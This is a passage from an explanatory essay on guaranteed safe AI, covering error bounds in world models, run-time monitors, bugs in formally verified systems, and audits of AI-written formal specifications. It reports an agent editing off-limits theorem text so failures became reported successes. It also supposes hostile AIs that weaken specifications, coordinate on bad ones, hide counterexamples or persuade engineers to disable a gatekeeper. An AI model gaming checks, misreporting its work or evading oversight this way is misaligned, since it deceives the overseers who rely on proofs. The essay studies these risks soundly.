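But the limit must hold on every road the car might meet. On ice, *a* might be only 0.5, and the stopping distance grows to 400 metres. A model that includes ice is more likely to be sound, but a car that always leaves 400 metres in front of it is no use in a city. In general, adding possibilities to a set of models lowers *δ*, but fewer plans then pass. A set that contained every conceivable world would reduce *δ* to zero, but hardly any useful plan would be safe in all of them.

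Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that people can produce sound overapproximations that still rule out enough to be useful. That seems too strong in general, since the braking limit is useful on a road kept free of ice. The criticism is more plausible for the open-ended settings where people most want guarantees about AI.

Ammann also mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned in a simulation. The hardest part to model was the soft rubber of the bat hitting the ball, and the researchers got good results by representing it with three extra springs. This is encouraging evidence that a crude model can be good enough for a difficult physical task, at least when a mistake only loses a point. But as Ammann acknowledges, the model isn't a sound overapproximation, because nobody proved a limit on its error.

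### Noticing that the model is wrong

Another defence is to keep checking the model while the system runs. A run-time monitor compares sensor readings with what the model allows. If water in the model can rise by at most 0.2 metres an hour and the real water rises by 0.3, the monitor hands control to a more cautious backup.

Suppose the monitor catches 90% of mismatches early enough for the backup to prevent harm. With *δ* at 1% and *ε* at one in a million, the bound falls from 1.0001% to 0.1001%. This improvement depends on the 90% figure, which somebody also has to estimate. The monitor can't react to anything its sensors don't measure, and it doesn't help if the backup relies on the same mistaken assumption, for example that the gates will open on command.

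Short time horizons help because errors have less time to grow. Suppose the predicted water level is wrong by 1 centimetre and the error doubles every day. After three days it is 8 centimetres, and after seven it is 1.28 metres, more than the one-metre margin the plan leaves after two storms. So Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it must shut down or switch to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

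Dickson similarly says that the best anyone can expect is guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. He thinks this is too little to deal with the main threats from AI, while Ammann thinks it could be very useful. She seems right about dams and power grids, where operators can measure the state again every few minutes. Short-term guarantees help much less when the harm comes late. A virus could spread for weeks before anyone noticed it, and no backup controller could recall it.

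Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea but says it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is a reasonable complaint about the word "guaranteed", but it is unfair if taken literally, because the guarantee depends on the model of the world and the monitor tests that model. One researcher who works on guaranteed safe AI agrees the name is misleading. He compares the approach to a few slices in a stack of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes and people hope the holes don't line up.

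### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Software gives the best evidence about where verified systems go wrong, because researchers can search it thoroughly. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. A distributed system is a group of computers that work together, often to keep a service running when one of them crashes. The rules they use to coordinate, called protocols, are notoriously hard to program correctly.

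The researchers found 16 bugs, in these places:

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The shim layer, mostly unverified code between the verified program and the network or disk | 11 | Verdi deleted its old saved data before the new copy was safely on disk |
| The verification tools | 3 | A tool could report success for an incorrect program |
| The specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
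| The verified protocols | 0 | – |

The study took more than eight months and included a specific search for mistakes in the protocols. Mature systems without proofs have many such mistakes, so the result is good evidence that the proofs worked.

Most of the other bugs came from false assumptions about the outside world. Chapar's design assumed a network that delivers every message exactly once, but its code used a connection that can lose or repeat messages. One repeated message could overwrite newer data with older data, and one lost message could prevent users of another server from ever seeing an update. Verdi assumed that a request would always arrive in one piece, and crashed when it didn't. In another case, the proof didn't cover memory use, and a function generated from verified code ran out of memory when one computer had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind.

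IronFleet's specification, like the one in the sorting example, left out a condition. It didn't require the program to ignore repeated requests. IronFleet did ignore them, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn this feature off, the altered program still passed verification. If a request to "add $10 to this account" arrived twice, the altered program could have added $20. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and didn't regard ignoring repeated requests as part of the property they had set out to prove.

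Hatfield-Dodds's remark about moving the problem around fits these results quite well, but moving it was useful. Each system had between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code, but the parts where the bugs occurred typically had only a few hundred. The researchers could therefore focus their tests on those parts, and their testing toolkit could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

The results are less encouraging about *δ*. In two of the three systems, the real network or disk behaved in ways that the proof's assumptions excluded. Three research prototypes are too few to establish a general rate, and nobody had used them long enough to find all the faults. Still, people design computer networks and write down their rules, which should make them easier to model than a river or a hospital, so 1% looks optimistic for the first version of a model of either.

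### Design rules and attackers

Omohundro argues that engineers already deal with a complicated world by following design rules. A chip designer follows rules about, for example, how far apart two wires must be, instead of calculating how every electron moves. Specialists have worked out these rules so that chips that follow them behave as intended. He wants people to write down the rules of mechanical, electrical and chemical engineering in a formal language and connect them to physics, so that AI can design machines that provably obey them.

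The analogy works for ordinary faults, since engineers rely on simplified models and most bridges stay up. But Dickson points out that these models estimate how often something will fail, and that many of those estimates come from past failures. The rules also describe materials, which don't deliberately exploit flaws in the rules.

An attacker can exploit physical effects that the model behind a proof leaves out. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program repeatedly reads certain rows of memory until bits change in neighbouring rows. This can get around a computer's security without breaking any rule in the usual model of how programs run, because that model doesn't include electrical interference between rows. A proof that a program never writes to a protected row can therefore be valid even if the program's reads change that row.

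Hatfield-Dodds uses this example to show that physical effects can lie outside the proof system, while Omohundro takes it as a reason to extend the system. He would add the chip's electromagnetic behaviour to the model, work out which patterns of reading are dangerous and have AI rewrite software so that it provably avoids them. He accepts that the problem can recur at a deeper level. For instance, an engineer may have a good model of steel beams, but an attacker could tamper with the steel at the factory.

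Extending the model after each attack works if people survive the attack and have time to learn from it. Rowhammer became public because researchers found and published it. An AI that found a similar effect first would have no reason to tell anyone, and the proof would look just as good as before.

### Networks too large to verify

Hatfield-Dodds says that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is "wildly larger" than verification tools can usefully handle. Its size is a problem even though its owner has an exact copy of every weight, which might make it seem easier to describe than a river.

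A proof about a large network may not be useful. It is easy to prove that a language model assigns each possible next word a probability between 0 and 1, because the last step of its calculation forces the numbers into that range. The proof works for a network of any size, but we can learn almost nothing from it about what the network will do. So the size of the largest network with some proved property is a poor measure of progress unless the property is also hard to satisfy.

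A common method is to replace each number in the calculation with an interval that certainly contains it. The resulting intervals are sound but can be far too wide. Omohundro gives the example of *x* − *x*, where *x* lies between 0 and 1. The answer is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic treats the two *x*'s as if they could differ and returns everything from −1 to 1. If each of 50 layers in a network doubled the width of an interval, an initial width of one millionth would grow to about a billion.

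Splitting the input into ten pieces shrinks the interval for *x* − *x* to between −0.1 and 0.1. But a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and splitting the range of each one into ten would give 10⁷⁸⁴ combinations. Better methods track how the numbers depend on one another, which narrows the intervals but takes much more computation.

Hatfield-Dodds offered $1,000 for a proof about a fairly small network that reads handwritten digits with at least 99% accuracy. The proof had to show how much the network's answer could change if one pixel changed by the smallest possible amount. Entrants could choose the weights but could not run the network as part of the proof.

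One reader proposed setting the first layer to turn every pixel fully black or white. The smallest change would never move a pixel across the boundary, so the answer would be exactly zero. Hatfield-Dodds said he would pay if this worked, though he thought it had little in common with any safety proof worth having. Like the program that returned an empty list, the network would meet the condition by avoiding the difficulty. But the idea shows that people can prove more about a network if they design it with the proof in mind.

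Computers also round numbers, so the order of a calculation can affect the result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, if you start with 10¹⁶, adding 1 and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, but subtracting 10¹⁶ and then adding 1 gives 1. The chips that run large models don't always add numbers in the same order, so a theorem about exact numbers may not hold for the running model. Intervals can allow for rounding, as Omohundro replies, but this makes them even wider.

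Proponents mostly avoid the problem by checking what the network produces. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) recommends having neural networks write verified programs, then using those programs instead of the networks. He reports that AI succeeds at writing both program and proof 82% of the time in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

Hatfield-Dodds favours such software where it works well, but he expects machine learning to remain better at many tasks. Recognising a pedestrian is one example, because nobody has formally defined what a pedestrian looks like to a camera. A company that limited itself to provable programs would have to give up those tasks or use an unverified network for them. He also thinks an AI built only to answer questions is easy to turn into one that acts. Someone can ask it for the best next action, send the answer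 to a robot and repeat.

### Predicting people

A critic who had done part of a PhD on generating programs automatically asked Ammann for a specification against exploiting human psychology. He also asked her to sketch how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology.

People's physical movements are fairly easy to bound. No pedestrian runs faster than 13 metres per second, so a self-driving car can assume that a pedestrian will be within 13 metres of her present position a second from now, whatever she is thinking.

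There is no comparable limit on what a message might persuade someone to do. A model in which any message could lead to any action is sound, but no message would pass, so the AI would have to stay silent. A narrower model might include the assumption that no message of up to 100 words will get a certain engineer to disable the gatekeeper. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ such messages, and the model is wrong if even one of them works. Experiments can test only a tiny fraction of them, and a hostile AI would search for one that the researchers missed.

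Designers can avoid some of this by limiting what a persuaded person can do. If no single engineer can disable the gatekeeper, persuading one of them isn't enough. Designers can also restrict the AI to outputs such as gate schedules, which leave little room for persuasion. Neither measure makes it safe to let the AI hold a conversation.

Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates' claims become narrower when they turn from why the work matters to whether it can be done. Something like this happened in 2024 in the comments on *Provably Safe AI*, an essay by Goldhaber and Omohundro. They present provable safety as a response to AI that may soon be superhuman, and say that a pause in AI development would not be stable. A reader asked how anyone could formalise human values and social systems. Omohundro answered that a good start would be to formalise mechanisms such as voting and prediction markets.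 The reader replied that this was more feasible but no longer looked like an alternative to a pause, since it would do nothing about AI-designed bioweapons.

Omohundro replied that the modest projects were only a first stage, and that more ambitious ones would need them as a foundation. That order makes sense, but it means that arguments for the first stage can't rely on the benefits of the last one, especially for people who expect superhuman AI within a few years.

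### The bet on an unpickable lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro suggest, among other projects, a mechanical lock that provably cannot be picked. Hatfield-Dodds called it "a beautifully compact crux" for the whole approach. A lock should be a relatively easy case because it is small, rigid and made of familiar materials, but it still has to resist clever people in the physical world.

He offered to bet that nobody would succeed, and a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* accepted, staking $1,000 against his $10,000. These are the terms:

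- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a formally verified design that rules out mechanical picking, or if manufacturers have made fewer than three consistent copies of it.
- If the lock exists by then, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick it. He wins if they succeed, and the proponent wins if they make credible attempts and fail.
- The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and the experts must be able to study it beforehand.
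- If the result is unclear or nobody seriously tries to pick the lock, each side gives half its stake to charity.

The team that runs the forum where they made the bet will settle disputes. A dispute could easily arise over what counts as picking, which the proof has to define. Readers asked whether the definition would cover an electronic key that senses the lock's parts and adjusts its shape. It presumably would not cover a robot arm that takes the real key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket. Omohundro suggested separating the part of the lock that reads the key from the part that checks it, so that an attacker who probes the keyhole learns nothing about the right key. He declined to bet, saying he had claimed only that such projects should happen.

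Leaving aside the charity outcome, the proponent breaks even if his chance of winning is about 9% (1 in 11). He later estimated that chance at below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. He didn't concede, and the first deadline is the end of 2026, so the bet is still unresolved.

If Hatfield-Dodds wins because nobody built the lock, the result will be better evidence of how many people wanted to work on one than of whether it is possible. A lock that experts studied and failed to open would be more informative, though it would have been tested only against the tricks they could think of.

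## Letting AI help write the specification

Proving that a lock can't be picked requires a formal definition of picking. A hospital or power grid would need many such definitions, and few people can write them. Since AI has become good at writing proofs, a natural next step is to have it write specifications too. Ammann wants AI to suggest parts of world models and point out gaps in specifications. She would keep human experts in charge, because full automation would expose people to the AI's mistakes or misalignment.

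### How the trust problem comes back

A proof checker can't compare a formal statement with what people want, because nobody has written that down in a formal language. In *Intent Formalization*, an article about AI-written software, Lahiri (2026) concludes that only the user can say whether a specification is correct.

Suppose a hospital wants a proof that a drug pump never gives a patient more than 10 milligrams in an hour, and asks an AI to write the specification. Let *dose*(*a*, *b*) be the amount the pump delivers between times *a* and *b*, in hours since midnight. The AI could write either of these:

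- Version A: for every whole number *h*, *dose*(*h*, *h* + 1) ≤ 10
- Version B: for every time *t*, *dose*(*t*, *t* + 1) ≤ 10

Version B covers every 60-minute period, but Version A covers only those that start on the hour. A pump that meets Version A can therefore deliver 10 milligrams at 2:59 and another 10 at 3:01. The kernel would accept a valid proof about either version.

The AI might write version A by mistake, because that version is easier to satisfy, or because the AI wants to harm patients. The hospital would see the same text in each case. The escape argument works because the motives of a proof's author can't affect the verdict, but the author of a specification decides what the verdict is about. Bob had a similar worry about letting an AI propose theorems.

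An AI that writes both the specification and the proof has an extra incentive to weaken the specification. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports similar behavior in tests of AI agents on verified programming. In early runs, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 often edited off-limits parts of the file, such as by adding an assumption to the theorem it had to prove. Some of these edits turned failures into reported successes. The researchers added a program that restored the original text, which is a good fix when a trusted original exists.

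### Reading the specification and leaving the proof

The most direct safeguard is for people to read the specification and leave the proof to the proof checker, which can save a lot of reading. For example, seL4 is a verified microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of memory. Its developers reported in 2009 that its top-level specification had about 4,900 lines, its C code about 8,700 and its proof about 200,000. A reader who trusts the checker can skip about 40 lines of proof for each line of specification.

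The specification is still more than half as long as the code, and the ratio is similar for small programs. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) collects 189 programming tasks in Lean, with a median of 4 lines of specification and 9 lines of code. Its longest specification has 62 lines, compared with 38 for its longest program.

People also miss mistakes in short specifications. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents 161 programming tasks with handwritten specifications. The writers spent an average of 25 minutes on each specification, and a colleague spent another 15 reviewing it. A year later, Sosso and colleagues audited the specifications with AI agents and judged 80 of the 161 to be arguably wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding.

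Many of the mistakes are easy to overlook. In 15 specifications, the writer had put "P and Q" where "if P then Q" was needed. For example, a program might be meant to satisfy "if the list is not empty, the output is its largest number". If the specification instead reads "the list is not empty and the output is its largest number", no program can meet it, because the input list could be empty. In another 12 specifications, missing brackets changed the meaning. In 21, the writer had misinterpreted the English description.

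An AI could translate a specification back into English for people who can't read logic. But "the pump never delivers more than 10 milligrams in an hour" is a natural description of both version A and version B, so that translation would hide the difference the hospital needs to notice, even if the AI was trying to help.

### Would a specification of human welfare be short enough to read?

Reading the seL4 specification at one line a minute takes about 82 hours, or two working weeks. One a thousand times as long would take one person about 40 years of full-time work. Nobody knows how long a specification of human welfare would be, but people can make one look short by moving the difficulty into the definitions.

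"The AI's plan leaves nobody worse off" could be written as a single line of logic, but to know what that line requires, a reader would have to understand the definitions of "worse off", "leaves" and everything they depend on. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for specifications that use neural networks to recognise some human concepts. If a network were used to recognise harm, the written part might fit on one page, but the specification would also include the network's weights, which nobody can read.

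The sceptic who imagined an alien's one-gigabyte proof also considered that alignment might be inherently inelegant, in which case people might need a program just to write down the theorem. The sceptic thought that dividing the statement among many experts might be the best anyone could do, but found this unsatisfying because each expert could approve a sensible-looking piece without anyone noticing that the pieces together meant something terrible.

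A readable specification of human welfare requires a compact definition of welfare. seL4's developers didn't face this problem, because they already had precise ideas about memory, permissions and processor time.

### Comparing specifications from several systems

People can also give the same request to several AI systems and have a prover check whether the resulting specifications are equivalent. If one system writes version A for the pump and another writes version B, the equivalence proof will fail, and someone can then ask why.

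Sosso and colleagues used a method like this for their audit. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 wrote specifications from the English descriptions and tried to prove them equivalent to the human-written ones. If an agent found no such proof was possible, it had to argue that one of the two specifications was wrong or that both were reasonable readings.

Claude's runs produced the final list of 81 flawed tasks, made up of the 80 with faulty specifications and one with a faulty supporting definition. Between them, GPT-5.4 and Kimi also flagged 77 of the 81, and they wrongly flagged 8 of the 80 sound tasks. This is strong evidence that comparison catches honest mistakes in short specifications.

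Proving programs correct was a much worse way to find the mistakes. Claude had to write a program for each human specification and prove that the program met it. Claude objected to only 44 of the 81 flawed tasks, and for 34 of the others it produced a valid proof that a program met the flawed specification.

Comparing specifications can't expose a mistake that every system makes. In three cases in the audit, a model's specification contained the same mistake as the human one, so the proof of equivalence succeeded. Suppose three systems each make a mistake on 10% of tasks. If their mistakes are independent, all three are wrong on only one task in 1,000. But if ambiguous requests mislead them all in the same way on 5% of tasks, adding more systems with the same weakness can't bring the rate of undetected mistakes below 5%. Models trained on much the same text are likely to share some weaknesses.

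Two specifications can also be equivalent because no program can satisfy either of them, as with "the output is both even and odd" and "the output is greater than itself". Claude proved two equivalences of this kind during the audit. One remedy is to require a working program for each specification, with a proof that the program meets it.

If the systems share an aim, their agreement may be no evidence that the specification is right. Several copies of a hostile AI could all write version A without communicating, much as Christiano's genies might coordinate. Using models from rival companies should make this harder, but Sosso and colleagues didn't test models that were trying to agree on a bad specification.

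Specifications can also disagree because the description is ambiguous, without anyone having made a mistake. One CLEVER task asks for dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but doesn't make clear whether a single-digit month is acceptable. In 13 tasks, the human specification was sound but none of Claude's specifications matched it, because the description allowed another reading. The researchers also asked Claude to write out all the reasonable readings of the 105 tasks that it hadn't matched on its second attempt. It produced 290 specifications, of which only 15 were provably equivalent to the human versions. So even for very small programs, a person may have to choose between readings.

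### Looking for surprising cases

Many people who can't read a specification can recognise a bad result. A tool could search for the largest dose that version A allows within a few minutes and show the two injections at 2:59 and 3:01 to a nurse, who would see the problem.

Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that does something similar for ordinary code. It generates several programs for a request, finds an input on which they differ and asks the user about one of the outputs. Suppose the request is for the elements that two lists share. TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, it discards the programs that keep duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%.

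Tools can also test a specification before anyone has written a program. They take inputs with correct outputs, alter the outputs, and check that the specification accepts the correct ones and rejects the altered ones. Lahiri gives an example of a specification that GPT-4 wrote for the shared-elements task. It required every element of the output to appear in both lists and no element to appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an automated test showed that, like the sorting specification, it always allowed an empty output, because it didn't require the output to include all the shared elements.

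People can check a counterexample themselves, so they don't have to trust the AI that found it, much as with a formal proof. But if the AI reports that it found nothing, people learn very little unless they trust it to have looked properly. A hostile AI could show people a few harmless oddities and leave out the fatal one. Rewarding rival systems for each counterexample would help, as long as the reward outweighed at least one system's incentive to hide the flaw.

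The search also depends on good tests. In a separate 2026 study that Sosso and colleagues cite, automated testing flagged 18 of the CLEVER tasks as defective, far fewer than the audit did. The nurse can recognise an obvious overdose, but she can't tell that the 10-milligram limit is too high if the harm appears only years later and no doctor yet knows about it.

### Proving the consequences people expect

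The hospital can write down what it expects and ask for proofs that the specification implies it, rather than wait for a tool to find a bad case. It might expect that the pump never delivers 15 milligrams within ten minutes. Version B implies this but version A doesn't, so an attempt to prove it from version A would fail, and the hospital would know to look again. The hospital should also ask for a proof that a pump that never delivers anything fails the specification. Neither version would pass this test, because both set only an upper limit.

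seL4's developers used this approach on a much larger scale. After the original proof, they proved that a system built on the kernel, if set up correctly, prevents programs from changing or reading data without permission. The result about reading doesn't cover what a program could learn from the timing of events. The developers knew about this gap and said so, whereas a team that had never thought of timing would have had the same proof and no warning.

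Expected consequences can also come from test cases. In the CLEVER audit, GPT-5.4 first wrote a specification with the same mistake as the human-written one. Its next run included test cases, which exposed the mistake.

But a list of true consequences may still be far too weak. Thakur and colleagues give an example from an earlier benchmark with AI-generated specifications. The task is to find the lowest cost of winning every vote in an election where some people will vote for free once enough others have joined. The specification required only that the cost not be negative, not exceed the price of paying everyone, and be zero in a few easy cases. A program that always answers 0 meets all these conditions. If AI also suggests the consequences, it may leave out the same thing it left out of the specification, by mistake or on purpose.

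### How well models write specifications

Researchers have measured AI's ability to write specifications in several ways. The table gives the results for tasks that are mostly short, self-contained programs.

| Study | Sample | How they judged the specifications | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thakur and colleagues, 2025 | 161 tasks in Lean | Machine-checked proof of equivalence to a human specification | At most 1.9% proved equivalent |
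| Ye and colleagues, 2025 | 189 tasks in Lean | Proof where possible, otherwise tests against a human specification | 52.3% correct for the best model |
| Bursuc and colleagues, 2025 | Five verified programs from each language and data source | Inspection by hand | About 9% too weak and another 15% badly translated |
| Sosso and colleagues, 2026 | The 161 CLEVER tasks | The agents' own judgement, with some inspection by the researchers | Up to 98.8% valid |
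| Sosso and colleagues, 2026 | The 80 CLEVER tasks with sound specifications | Machine-checked proof of equivalence | Up to 81.3% proved equivalent |

The results range from 1.9% to 98.8% partly because the models improved and partly because the studies measured different things. In the original CLEVER test, up to 87% of the AI specifications at least compiled. But a model had only ten minutes for the whole task, and a faithful specification counted as a failure if the model couldn't prove it equivalent to the human one. So the 1.9% figure is a poor measure of how often the specifications were faithful.

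Ye and colleagues partly avoided this problem by using tests when a prover couldn't settle the question. A typical task had 5 correct examples and 12 incorrect ones. The best model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and correct specifications for 52.3%, but it could prove only 4.9% of the given programs correct in one attempt.

A year later, agents had become much better at proof. In the original CLEVER study, the best result was 14 programs with proofs that they met the human specifications. GPT-5.4 managed 105 in one run, including 72 of the 78 tasks (92%) where the specification was sound and the task was feasible. In its best single run, Claude wrote specifications that matched 58 of the 80 sound ones (72.5%). These comparisons are rough, because the newer agents had better tools and an hour or more for each step. They suggest that on tasks like these, agreeing on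 what to prove has become harder than proving it, as pessimists would expect. But most of Claude's unmatched specifications were reasonable readings of the description rather than mistakes.

The 98.8% figure for valid specifications needs more caution. It counts a task as a success if any of Claude's three runs produced a valid specification, and agents running on the same model that wrote the specifications judged whether they were valid. Sosso and colleagues inspected the results and found Claude's arguments reliable. The CLEVER team confirmed the mistakes in its own specifications but didn't separately confirm that Claude's were right.

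The hand inspection by Bursuc and colleagues is smaller but easier to interpret. In about a quarter of the cases where AI produced a program with an accepted proof, the specification was too weak or badly translated. An AI judge had already compared the translated specifications with their originals. The proofs in these cases were still valid, but for different tasks from the ones intended.

There is also some evidence from outside these short exercises. Lahiri reports that AI-written conditions caught one in eight of the real bugs in a collection from large Java projects. A system called 3DGen turned written standards for 20 network formats into formal specifications, and a verified compiler then produced code from them. Those standards already described in detail what the code should do. Research mathematics can be harder to state correctly, even for people, as the mistakes in the Annals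 statements showed.

### Whether an audit can find the right concept

Proponents of guaranteed safe AI think an explicit specification has a large advantage over the values of a trained model. Ammann points out that many different people can examine a specification, object to it and improve it. A company can also publish a constitution for its model, but nobody can tell just from reading it how it will affect the model's behaviour. Another researcher working on the approach thinks that reducing the specification gap to an acceptable size involves easier conceptual problems than alignment does.

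The CLEVER audit is a good example of what Ammann has in mind. Outsiders found specific mistakes, the team agreed with them, and the next version will include the corrections. Nobody can yet list the mistakes in a language model's values and correct them one by one. Being able to do this with a specification seems to be an advantage for ordinary software, although the audit also shows that a specification can be open to inspection for a year with half its entries wrong.

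Pessimists can answer that the auditors already knew what each program was for, because each task came with an English description and examples with correct answers. When two specifications disagreed, the auditors could usually tell which one to change. If two AIs gave different formal definitions of human welfare, people might have no way to decide between them. They might also accept a definition that both AIs had got wrong, because it fit every example anyone had thought of.

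Auditing can still help with moral concepts. People disagree about what welfare is, but nearly everyone agrees that poisoning a city reduces it, so auditors could immediately reject a definition that implied otherwise. Thousands of such cases could rule out many bad definitions. The remaining definitions might still differ on situations that have never occurred. For example, they might differ on whether a digital copy of a person counts as the same person. A powerful AI could bring such situations about.

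The measurements can show how well people and AI formalise tasks whose purpose people already understand. They also give proponents a reason to rely less on human readers and more on comparisons and tests. They can't settle the argument about human welfare, because researchers can score a specification only if they have a correct answer or someone who can recognise one. A model that got every CLEVER task right might still be unable to define welfare, and if it did find a good definition, people would have no correct answer to check it against.
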